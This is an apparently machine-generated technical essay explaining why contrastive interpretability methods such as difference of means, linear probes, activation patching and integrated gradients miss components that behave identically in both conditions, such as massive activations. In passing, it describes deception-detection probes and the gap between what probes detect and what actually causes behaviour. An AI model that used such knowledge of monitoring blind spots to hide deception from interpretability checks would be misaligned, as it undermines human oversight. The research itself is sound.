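# Why contrastive interpretability methods miss components that behave the same in both conditions

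## Contrastive methods and the components they compare

Researchers use contrastive interpretability methods to study how a neural network works internally. They run the network on two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, such as honest and deceptive prompts, record the values it computes internally, and look for what changes. The methods take little compute, and safety researchers rely on them to detect deception in language models or to find the neurons that respond to harmful requests. However, the methods miss any part of the network that does the same thing on both sets of inputs, even when the network could not produce the behaviour without it.

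### The running sum inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then adds to these lists, one layer after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the result the residual stream: at any depth, the vector at a token is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still start from this picture. In simplified notation it reads

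stream after layer n = embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionₙ + MLPₙ)

The formula leaves out a rescaling step that comes before each block, but for most purposes the sum is a good guide.

The components that add to the stream are attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head takes information from the vectors of other tokens, usually earlier ones, and adds a transformed version of it to the current token's vector. Each layer has many heads, which work in parallel and whose outputs add up. An MLP block works on each token separately and consists of thousands of neurons. In the classic design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector and passes it through a non-linear function. The result sets how much of one fixed vector the neuron adds back to the stream.

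Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions that represent concepts. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space, and its dot product with an activation measures the direction's strength on that input. A model's tendency to refuse requests, for example, varies partly with the strength of a direction in the residual stream.

A component is a part of a model whose output a researcher can read and replace. Its activation is the number or vector it outputs on a given input. Some studies work with a single coordinate of the residual stream, and "unit" usually means either such a coordinate or a neuron.

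### One contrast from start to finish

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, compared the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a small language model. The prompts have the same length and differ in one word. Tuomi ran the model on each and saved the residual stream at the last word, "was", after every layer. When the middle layers are translated into vocabulary through the model's own output matrix, both prompts give filler such as "not" and "more", which could follow almost anything. Subtracting the cold prompt's residual stream from the hot prompt's gives "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from the eighth layer on. The reverse subtraction gives words like "grooming", because a cold dog is an animal.

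One pair also carries accidents of wording. The usual remedy is to average over many prompts in each condition:

v = (mean activation in condition A) − (mean activation in condition B)

This method, the difference of means, goes back to work from 2023 and 2024 that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises. Activation Addition took the difference from one pair of prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition averaged over many pairs. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* uses the averaged version because it is simple and well supported. But averaging does not remove every incidental difference. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, and the vector then picks up those differences too.

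Researchers can use v as a steering vector, adding a multiple of it to the stream while the model writes to push the output towards condition A. They can also use v as a classifier by taking its dot product with a new activation, where a high score suggests condition A. More often, they fit a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that learns its weights from activations in the two conditions.

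Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did both with deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 306 true statements, cut the last five words from each, and placed the truncated statement after a system prompt that described the assistant as either honest or deceptive. They recorded activations only on the truncated statement, for instance "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", which is identical in both conditions, so any difference must come from the system prompt. They write that differencing paired data of this kind "cancels whatever the pair shares".

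Their probes separated held-out pairs of the same sort almost perfectly. The best probe scored a deceptive example above an honest one 99% of the time on a new test set where, again, only the context made an answer deceptive, and 71% of the time on another where the answers themselves differed (guessing would give 50%). Steering by adding the difference of means strongly shifted the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a transcript was deceptive when the material was familiar. But it hardly changed the replies the model wrote on the two new test sets. Another model graded how deceptive those replies were on a ten-point scale, and the grades moved by at most 1.4 points. So a direction can separate two conditions well but do little to cause the behaviour.

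A third use of the difference is to rank units. *SEAL* (2026) takes each neuron's mean activation on harmful prompts, subtracts its mean on benign ones, and keeps the neurons whose absolute difference is more than two standard deviations above the average. It calls these neurons, about 3% of the total, "safety-critical". The name is stronger than the formula justifies, because the formula does not measure how the model's safety changes when such a neuron stops working.

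Unlike the other methods in this family, activation patching changes the model's computation instead of only recording it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations. She then runs the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the model handles the landmark. The method is contrastive even without an explicit subtraction, because the patch can change the output only if the component's activation differs between the two runs.

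### Varying with a condition and being necessary for a behaviour

These methods are good at finding components that vary between two conditions. Whether a behaviour needs a component is a separate matter.

A component is condition-invariant if its activation is the same, or nearly the same, in both conditions of a given comparison. The same component can be invariant in one comparison and vary in another. For example, some part of the model presumably represents that the Colosseum prompt is in English. It will look invariant when the other prompt is an English sentence about the Louvre, but it will vary when the other prompt is the Colosseum sentence in Italian.

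A component is causally necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails or clearly weakens when the component's contribution is removed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) states the condition for a single input: the output would have been different if the component had been set to zero. The paper also warns that a successful patch does not establish necessity. The patch shows that changing a component is enough to change the output, but other routes through the model may have the same effect.

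Ablation tests necessity directly by replacing a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input and measuring the damage. The simplest such value is zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method for attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed heads one at a time from BERT, an early transformer with 144 heads, and found that most contributed little. But some heads matter a great deal. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing the top five heads for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on those problems by 40.6% and its score on general tasks by 1.0%. Zeroing five random heads cut the GSM8K score by about 6%.

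Setting a head's output to zero is blunt, but *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does so deliberately to switch heads off completely. It notes that replacing the output with its average can leave in place whatever does not change from prompt to prompt. A small effect can also mislead because of what Heimersheim and Nanda describe as backup heads, which take over part of the work when another head fails and make that head look less important than it is.

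Neither property implies the other, and published examples exist for all four combinations.

In syntax, some units that vary between conditions are also necessary. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical, for 67 English constructions. For each construction, they picked the 1% of residual-stream units whose activation sizes best separated the two versions. They then set those units to zero and tested on new pairs whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Averaged over seven models, accuracy fell by 7.61%, against 1.68% for random units. The drop ranged from 20.91% in Gemma to 0.76% in DeepSeek, so in at least one model the selected units varied reliably but mattered very little.

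Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for components that vary without being necessary. They took a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it down into features, which are directions from a dictionary learned by a separate network. Some of the features that weighed heavily in the probe also strongly influenced the model's own true-or-false answer. Ablating these flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Because 6% is above the random rate, the probe-only features are better described as hardly necessary than as unnecessary. Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers chose the features, since a selection that accounted for each feature's activity flipped 17.6%.

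*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) has a cleaner null result, in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could decode many task variables from the network's activations, but removing the probes' directions had about as little effect as removing random ones. This does not prove that the network ignores the information, because it may get it from elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that the information a probe decodes can survive the removal of the probe's direction.

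The most important case here is a component that is both constant and indispensable. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a handful of enormous values in the residual stream, typically at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, which has at most four such values, the largest averaged about 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical activation is around 0.2. Setting these values to zero at a single layer reduced mean accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, and the model lost the ability to predict ordinary text. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. Fixing the four values at their averages also had no effect, which shows that the model depends on their size and hardly at all on their small variations.

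Contrastive methods are poorly suited to finding massive activations. In a model that processes text from left to right, the state at the first token depends on that token alone. Two prompts that open with the same word, as the hot-dog pair does, therefore have identical massive activations there, and the difference is zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the near-constant states that these activations produce as working like "implicit parameters of the model". It also shows that a different design or training set-up can suppress massive activations without making a language model worse. So although a particular trained model needs them, one could build another that does not.

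Many components are both constant and dispensable. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 models and found that on average more than 12% of attention heads are idle on a given input. The most reliable sign of an idle head was an output much smaller than those of other heads in the same layer. When they zeroed the idle heads, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 1% of the original. A head that outputs almost nothing in both conditions will show almost no difference between them. However, different heads are idle on different inputs, so the result doesn't justify removing any head permanently.

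A contrast alone cannot distinguish the massive activation from the idle head. Both give a difference near zero, so a researcher who ranks components by difference will put them together at the bottom of the list. Patching has the same problem, even though it is an intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it misses any that the swap doesn't affect, such as whatever makes the model answer with the name of a country, which the model presumably needs in order to say "Germany" at all.

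A condition-invariant component without which the behaviour fails is an infrastructure component. If a behaviour depends on one, which methods can detect it?

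## How subtraction removes what two conditions share

Ablation can detect an infrastructure component because it removes the component's whole contribution. A network with only two components is enough to show why contrastive methods cannot detect one.

Component A outputs a number s, component B outputs a number g, and the network outputs g × s. A outputs +1 on prompt P and −1 on prompt Q, while B outputs 3 on both, so the network outputs 3 on P and −3 on Q. Here s determines the sign of the output and g determines its size. Transformers contain many such products. For example, an attention head multiplies what it reads from each token by an attention weight.

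The network depends equally on A and B. Zeroing either one makes the output 0 on both prompts, which removes the difference between P and Q. (Replacing B with its average over the two prompts would not change the output, since that average is also 3.) Yet the contrastive methods attribute the whole effect to A and none to B.

### Averages and probes

To see what a difference of means does, split each activation into parts:

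activation = part shared by both conditions + part due to the condition + everything else that varies between prompts

If the two sets of prompts are otherwise well matched, the last term has the same average in both. Subtracting one average from the other then gives

(shared + part due to P) − (shared + part due to Q) = part due to P − part due to Q

Subtracting one condition's activations from the other's cancels the part they share, however large it is. In the example, the activations of A and B are (1, 3) on P and (−1, 3) on Q, so the difference is (2, 0). A steering vector built from this difference changes A's activation but not B's, and a ranking by difference puts B last.

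The sum of the two vectors is (0, 6), which keeps B and cancels A. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, use both operations on pairs of activations. They call the matrix of differences the displacement matrix and the matrix of sums the commonality matrix, because features common to a pair remain in the sum. The recorded activations therefore still contain the information about B, but the sum also contains everything else the prompts share, most of which may have nothing to do with the behaviour.

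Averaging can also cancel differences between the two conditions. Suppose a component writes +1 on honest prompts about history and −1 on honest prompts about science, and the reverse on deceptive prompts. Its output changes on every matched pair, but its average is 0 in both conditions, so the difference of means is 0. Comparing the pairs one at a time would reveal these changes.

A linear probe cannot use a constant either. Its score for an example is

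score = (weight on A × s) + (weight on B × g) + bias

Since g is always 3, the second term adds the same amount to every score. It therefore can't separate P from Q, and the bias can produce the same shift on its own. Training usually penalises large weights but not a large bias, which drives the weight on B to zero. Without the penalty, some weight on B may remain from the random starting values, but it carries no information about B.

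B may also vary from prompt to prompt independently of the condition. If some of that variation also affects the measurement of A, the probe can improve its accuracy by subtracting a multiple of B. B then gets a nonzero weight because it corrects for noise, and that weight does not measure how much the behaviour depends on B.

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels, and it includes a subtraction step before training. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced it as a test of whether a model represents a statement as true. Each question appears twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". The probe turns each version's activation into a probability that the answer is true, and training pushes the two probabilities to add up to one and to move away from 0.5.

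The trouble is that the most obvious difference between the versions is the last word. To remove it, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) explains, the method normalises each side separately. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) gives the formula for the "Yes" side:

normalised activation = (activation − mean of all "Yes" activations) / standard deviation of all "Yes" activations

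The "No" side has its own mean subtracted in the same way. This removes the last word's constant effect, but it also removes anything else that stays constant across the questions. If B writes 3 on both sides of every question, its contribution is 0 after the subtraction, so even the sum of a pair no longer includes it.

The training objective also favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and a constant component has no variance. Schouten and Bloem analysed the objective in Llama-2-7B and found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards these high-variance directions. Without that term, accuracy on a set of film reviews fell from 87% to 60%.

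### Patching

Patching needs no averages and makes no assumption that the network is linear, but the outcome for B is the same. For a patch from P into Q:

effect of the patch = output of Q with the P activation − output of Q with its own activation

If a component's activation is the same in both conditions, patching it changes nothing, so the measured effect is exactly zero whatever the later layers do. Patching A changes the output from −3 to 3, an effect of 6. Patching B replaces a 3 with another 3, so the output stays the same and the effect is 0.

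Reversing the direction of patching does not help. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends testing both directions. Patching from the prompt that shows the behaviour into the other one tests sufficiency, and patching the opposite way tests necessity. This is good advice for components that vary between the prompts. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes a behaviour that needs two components to be active. Restoring only one of them achieves nothing, but corrupting either one destroys the behaviour. If the behaviour needs just one of the two, the pattern reverses. B, however, has the value 3 in both prompts, so patching in either direction replaces 3 with 3. Patching can test necessity only against values from the other prompt, and that prompt has no different value for B.

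Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, puts the gap between patching and ablation into two formulas. He assumes that components add their outputs to the residual stream and that a fixed weight turns each output into a push on the final decision. Then:

effect of patching = weight × (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt)

effect of ablation = −weight × activation on this prompt

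The effect of patching therefore depends on the difference between two activations, while the effect of ablation depends on the level of one. Khemais proves that neither effect sets a limit on the other.

Khemais's own example shows how patching can exaggerate a component's importance. In its smallest version, two components each write 1 on one prompt and −½ on the other, and the sign of their sum decides the answer. The sums are 2 and −1, so the answers differ. Patching either component into the second prompt raises the sum from −1 to ½, which flips the answer. Zeroing either one raises the sum only to −½, so the answer doesn't change. Khemais also found this pattern in a small transformer he trained on a synthetic task. At one site, a patch pushed the output past that of the source prompt, but removing the same site from the weights left most answers correct.

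B is the opposite case, with a difference of zero and a large level. Khemais does not construct this case, but his formulas allow it. They also give the correct effect of ablating B, although A and B multiply and his model only adds. On Q, B's output of 3 reaches the decision with a weight of s = −1, so ablating B should change the final output by −(−1) × 3 = 3, which matches the actual change from −3 to 0.

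### Multiplying the difference by a gradient

Patching every component of a large model is slow, because each patch needs its own run. Nanda describes a cheaper approximation called attribution patching. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly:

score = (activation on P − activation on Q) × gradient on Q

Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to score all components. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

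On Q, the gradient for A is g = 3, so A scores 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient for B is s = −1, so B scores 0 × (−1) = 0. The output is sensitive to B, but the difference in B's activation is zero, so B would score zero whatever its gradient. The true effect of patching B is also zero, so the approximation is exact here. Nanda found the approximation poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small, but good for attention heads and most other outputs. He regards false negatives as more serious than false positives in a method meant for finding candidates, since a researcher can check a false positive afterwards but has no reason to go back to a component with a low score.

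Integrated gradients reduces the approximation error by following the gradient over a whole path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to divide a network's prediction among its input features, such as the pixels of an image. The method compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information:

score of a feature = (its value in the input − its value in the baseline) × average gradient along the straight line between them

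Later work, such as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), extends the idea from inputs to internal neurons. Researchers also use it to find circuits, the sets of components behind a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) use two methods that multiply by the difference in activation between two prompts. One multiplies it by the gradient averaged between the prompts, and the other replaces the gradient with a different signal. The methods' scores agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but both methods must give zero to a component like B because its activation difference is zero.

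### Why the account looks complete

With Q as the baseline and P as the input, s moves from −1 to 1 while g stays at 3. The gradient for A is 3 all along the line, so A scores 2 × 3 = 6. B scores 0 because its value does not change. The scores add up to 6, the full difference between the outputs, 3 − (−3).

This holds in general because integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means the scores always sum to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. A program can only sample the gradient at a limited number of points, usually between 20 and 300, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend that developers add up the scores and use more points if the total is off.

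A researcher who runs this check on A and B will find nothing wrong, because all 6 points are attributed and no unexplained effect remains that might lead her to B. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the scores as "a complete account of function change". The guarantee therefore covers only the change between two of a function's values, and a component can be essential to the function without contributing to that change.

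The other axioms do not require a non-zero score for B. One requires a non-zero score for a feature when the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their predictions differ, so it does not apply to B, which is the same in both. Another, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any variable that the function ignores. A variable that the function uses can also score zero, as B does.

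The scores depend on the baseline. Suppose that the baseline sets both s and g to zero and the input is still P. As the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the gradient for A rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, and the gradient for B rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. A scores 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, and B scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The total is 3, which again equals the change in output. This account and the one that left B out are therefore equally complete, so completeness is no basis for preferring either; they explain changes from different baselines. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue more generally that an attribution has meaning only relative to assumptions such as the reference, and that researchers should report those assumptions with the result.

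Even a variable that changes can score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. The first number is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input, so it receives the whole score. The second number scores zero, although setting it to zero would bring the output back to zero. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics instead gives each number half the score. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

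### Black pixels

Researchers who work with images met the same problem years earlier. Their usual baseline is a black image, in which every pixel is zero. If a pixel in the photograph is also black, its difference from the baseline is zero, so its score is zero too.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale. The network recognises the animal, but the map of important pixels leaves out its black parts. The article calls the method "blind to the color you use as a baseline". Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) also found that maps made with a zero baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects (*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*).

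*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also gives a medical example. A model predicts a patient's risk from several measurements, including blood sugar, and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the patient's blood sugar and the baseline are both zero, blood sugar gets no credit for the high-risk prediction, even though a blood sugar of zero would be fatal.

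A black image is meant to represent missing information, and the article points out that a baseline should by definition give no credit to what is missing. The second prompt in a language-model experiment doesn't represent missing information, because the model processes it with the same machinery, fully active. The blind spot, which is an awkward side effect when the baseline is a black image, is therefore built into the comparison of prompts.

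### Differences that are small but not zero

In real models, few activations match exactly across conditions. If B's output fluctuates around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a researcher averages it over 100 prompts in each condition, the two averages will typically differ by about 0.04 by chance alone. What happens to a component with a small difference depends on the method and on why the component matters.

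Suppose component C writes 0.01 on P and 0 on Q, and later layers multiply this by 500. Component D writes 10 on P and 0 on Q, but later layers multiply it by only 0.001. Ranking by the size of the difference puts D far ahead of C. Patching reverses the order, because C changes the output by 5 and D by 0.01. SEAL's rule for selecting neurons, which keeps only those with unusually large differences, would discard C. Patching and its gradient versions would find it, because their scores include the effect of later layers.

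But patching does not recover every component with a small difference. If B writes 3.01 on P and 2.99 on Q, the outputs are 3.01 and −2.99. Patching B's value from P into Q changes the output by only 0.02, while patching A changes it by 5.98. Yet zeroing B reduces the output to zero on both prompts. The network depends on the level of B, but patching tests only the small difference between B's values on the two prompts. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are a real example.

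Patching one component at a time can also miss components that work only together. Tuomi found this in the contrast between "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". He split the difference between the two prompts into directions for being edible, being a pet and being hot, then moved the cold-dog activation towards the hot-dog one along each. At layer 20 of Phi-2, food words' share of the combined prediction for food and animal words rose from 0 to 0.03 for the edible direction and to 0.01 for the pet direction. Moving along both raised it to 0.98. The direction for heat had no effect, although it made up a large part of the difference. The separate effects add up to far less than the joint effect, so patching one component at a time lacks the completeness of integrated gradients.

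### Cancellation in language models

Exact cancellation occurs in language models, including in a standard example of patching. Nanda compares "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary", with a version in which Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". The prompts are identical up to the name of the giver. GPT-2 Small reads from left to right, so all its activations before that name are identical too. Swapping these activations changes nothing, so Nanda is right that, for patching, the tokens there "obviously don't matter". But those tokens include the only mention of Mary in the first prompt, and the model would have no way to arrive at her name without it.

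Nanda lists other things the comparison cannot reveal, such as how the model recognises that the next word should be a name. He presents this as an advantage, because the researcher can study one part of the computation without understanding the rest.

The usual way of scoring the answers adds a second subtraction. Nanda measures the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", so a component that raises both scores equally doesn't change the difference. This also affects methods that aren't contrastive. If a researcher ablates such a component, some other word may score higher than both names, but the difference between the names stays the same and the ablation appears harmless. To notice the damage, the researcher must also check whether the model still answers with a name.

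Tuomi shows this cancellation by translating activations into words. One example compares the activations on the last word of "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". Phi-2 predicts "is" after both prompts, and in the late layers both activations translate to "is". The difference between them translates to words about places in one direction and words about money in the other, without "is". Some components of Phi-2 must produce "is" after both prompts, but the subtraction removes their contribution. Tuomi recommends choosing prompts with the same next word so that the subtraction removes the shared prediction, which would otherwise obscure the content he wants to read.

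Tuomi subtracted the average activation over 100 ordinary English sentences from the activation for "My grandmother said that the hot dog was". The average alone translates into articles, prepositions and punctuation. After the subtraction, food words rank highest in the late layers. The subtraction therefore removes everyday grammar, among other things, although a model could hardly continue the sentence without it.

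Tuomi warns that when something is missing from the translated difference, this "is not evidence of its absence from the state". His warning concerns differences that are too faint to show up in the translation or that do not line up with any word. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the translated difference between "hot dog" and "cold dog" at the word "dog" contains no clear food word. But a linear probe that Tuomi trained on other food and animal nouns classified "dog" with near certainty as food in "hot dog" and as an animal in "cold dog", so the distinction was present in the state.

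Faint differences and cancelled components need different remedies. Tuomi strengthened a faint difference by averaging over several comparisons, such as hot dog against angry dog, old dog and stray dog. In Pythia-1.4B, this moved the best food word from rank 17 to rank 3. Adding more such comparisons cannot recover anything that all the prompts share, because each comparison subtracts it.

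## Kinds of component that a contrast leaves out

A comparison can miss components for different reasons, and the reason determines how a researcher could find them. Some have nearly the same output on almost any text, so no choice of prompts will reveal them. Others respond to something that is the same in both prompts, and a second prompt that differs in that respect would reveal them. Still others set the strength of a signal whose content comes from elsewhere.

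### Near-constant outputs

Massive activations are the best-documented case of a near-constant output. At layer 8 of Phi-2, Tuomi measured a residual-stream vector length (norm) of 941 at the first token and about 45 at the others.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues traced how such values arise in Llama 2 7B. The first token can take information only from itself, so the attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every prompt, which turns its vector towards one direction. An early MLP block produces the spike by roughly squaring the vector's component along that direction and multiplying it by a large factor. The spike persists through the middle layers until a late block adds almost the same values with the opposite sign. It hardly matters which token comes first, since at least 98.4% of vocabulary items produced a spike in first position in each of seven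 models.

Researchers still dispute what triggers the spike. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single coordinate of the MLP block's input determines whether the spike appears, and argues that an earlier explanation from the same year holds for only a few models.

Normalisation makes the spiking tokens even more alike. Before each block, the model divides the vector by its length:

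normalised vector = √(number of entries) × vector / length of vector

When a few entries are in the thousands, they account for almost the whole length of the vector, so dividing by that length shrinks every other entry to nearly nothing. These large entries also keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. As a result, very different first words end up with almost the same normalised vector.

Attention heads make use of this stable vector. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token contains anything useful to it. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that such heads make up 43 to 78% of all attention heads in language models with about a billion active parameters. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites the common interpretation of the sink as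 an implicit "no-op", an operation that does nothing. It also cites an analysis according to which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

A sink head can still show up in a contrast, because it may attend mostly to the first token in one condition and to an informative word in the other, which makes its output differ. Li and Subramani used a contrastive method to find the components that recur across six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, including a head that attends 7.9 times as much to the start of the text as to the body of the prompt. The constant state at the first token, which makes the sink possible, does cancel. Most models are meant to be run with a special start-of-text token before every prompt, so the state there is identical in all prompts and the cancellation is exact.

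Without that token, prompts may begin with different words, and the opposite problem can arise. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B varies little relative to its average, but its standard deviation of 141 is far larger than a typical activation. If a researcher averages this largest activation over 100 prompts in each condition, chance will typically produce a difference of about 20. A ranking by raw difference could then put the massive activation first, even though its variation hardly affects the model. Tuomi saw a related effect when he changed "The" to "the" at the start of the cold-dog prompt. At layer 20, the best food word in the translated difference fell from rank 3 to rank 12. His remedy is to open both prompts with the same few words, which makes the comparison cleaner and guarantees that the massive activation cancels.

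Whether a model needs its massive activations varies a good deal. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set them to zero in a range of models and measured perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. These are some of their results on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
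| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Massive activations are therefore essential in LLaMA-3.2-3B but dispensable in OPT-6.7B. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator that separates the two cases, so researchers have to test each model.

In the models that do need them, massive activations seem to act as a constant term that the architecture does not otherwise provide. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues gave every attention head of a GPT-2 model an extra key and value, learned as constants, and the trained model developed no massive activations. But Owen and colleagues found that the same change does not prevent massive activations in some other models.

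Attention sinks can also exist without massive activations, so a researcher who finds no massive activations in a model can't conclude that it has no sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with a second normalisation step after each block, its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of how common sinks are barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that a gate on the attention output halved the largest values and left attention to the first token about the same.

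### Responses to context that both prompts share

Many components vary a lot across ordinary text but not between two particular prompts. An example would be whatever makes a model answer with a country after both the Merkel and the Biden prompts.

Xu's results show that a model can score the right name above the wrong one yet fail to answer with a name at all. The prompts follow the pattern of Nanda's example about John, Mary and the bag. OLMoE-1B-7B gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts. But the right name ranks first among all words on only 58.6%, because on about 41% of prompts a function word or punctuation mark outranks both names. As in Nanda's comparison, swapping the names would cancel the effect of any components that favour names over other words. Xu's figures don't identify these components, but they suggest that the model's success depends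 on them.

Position in the text is another shared property. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found directions in Gemma 2 2B whose strength tracks the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. They suggest that a model needs this information to predict, for instance, where a full stop belongs. Tuomi recommends prompts of equal length so that position cancels out. Matching lengths is sensible when position is a nuisance, but it also removes the components that track position from the contrast, including any that the behaviour depends on.

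### Scaling and gating

A component can also affect the output by changing how strongly other signals count. Suppose the part of the final vector that determines the next word has length 3, and another component writes a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that the output matrix maps almost to zero. The total length is then 5, so after normalisation the useful part makes up 3/5 of the vector's length. Without the other component, the useful part would make up the full length. The word scores would be about 1.67 times as large, and the model would give its first choice a higher probability, but the ranking of the words would not change.

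Sun and colleagues found directions of this kind near the end of Gemma 2 2B. The strength of one pair correlated strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next word. Removing the pair made the model more confident. This effect shrank substantially when the researchers held the normalisation factor fixed, so the pair works largely through normalisation.

If two prompts leave the model equally uncertain, a component that adjusts the model's confidence will write the same amount on both, so its contribution cancels out in the contrast. An ablation that measures only accuracy would miss it too, because the top-ranked word stays the same. A researcher would have to measure confidence as well to find it.

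Contrastive methods often don't score normalisation steps. Li and Subramani, for example, score attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons. The normalisation in some models also adds a learned shift that is the same for every input, and Tuomi notes that this shift cancels in the difference between two prompts.

Gates raise the question of how finely to divide the model. In the Llama models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers that the MLP block computes from the same input:

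neuron output = gate × content

A neuron's gate and content can behave like A and B in the two-component network, with the content changing sign between the prompts while the gate stays the same. Contrasting the outputs of whole neurons easily finds such a neuron because its output changes. But if the researcher contrasts the gate and the content separately across the prompts, the method finds only the content.

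### Heads that copy from the context

Some attention heads do the same thing on almost any text. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the token after it. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the score of B.

Previous-token heads and induction heads often work together. In the text "Anna Berg phoned Tom, and then Anna", a previous-token head records at "Berg" that the word before was "Anna". At the second "Anna", an induction head uses that record to attend to "Berg" and makes it more likely to be predicted as the next word.

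A head that always does the same job can still show up in a contrast if its output differs between the two prompts. If the second prompt has "Holm" in place of "Berg", the induction head's attention pattern is the same in both prompts, but it copies "Berg" in one and "Holm" in the other. A difference of means can therefore detect the head, and patching it can change the answer. If the second prompt instead replaces "Tom" with "Ben", the induction head copies "Berg" both times, so its output cancels in the contrast even though the model's answer still depends on it.

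The previous-token head is harder to find. At the surname, it writes the same record, "the word before was Anna", in both the "Berg" and "Holm" prompts. The induction head needs this record, but the contrast cancels it out. The previous-token head's output does differ one token later, at "phoned", where it copies the surname itself, but the induction head does not use that copy. A researcher who patches the previous-token head position by position would therefore find an effect, if any, at "phoned", where its output matters least for this behaviour.

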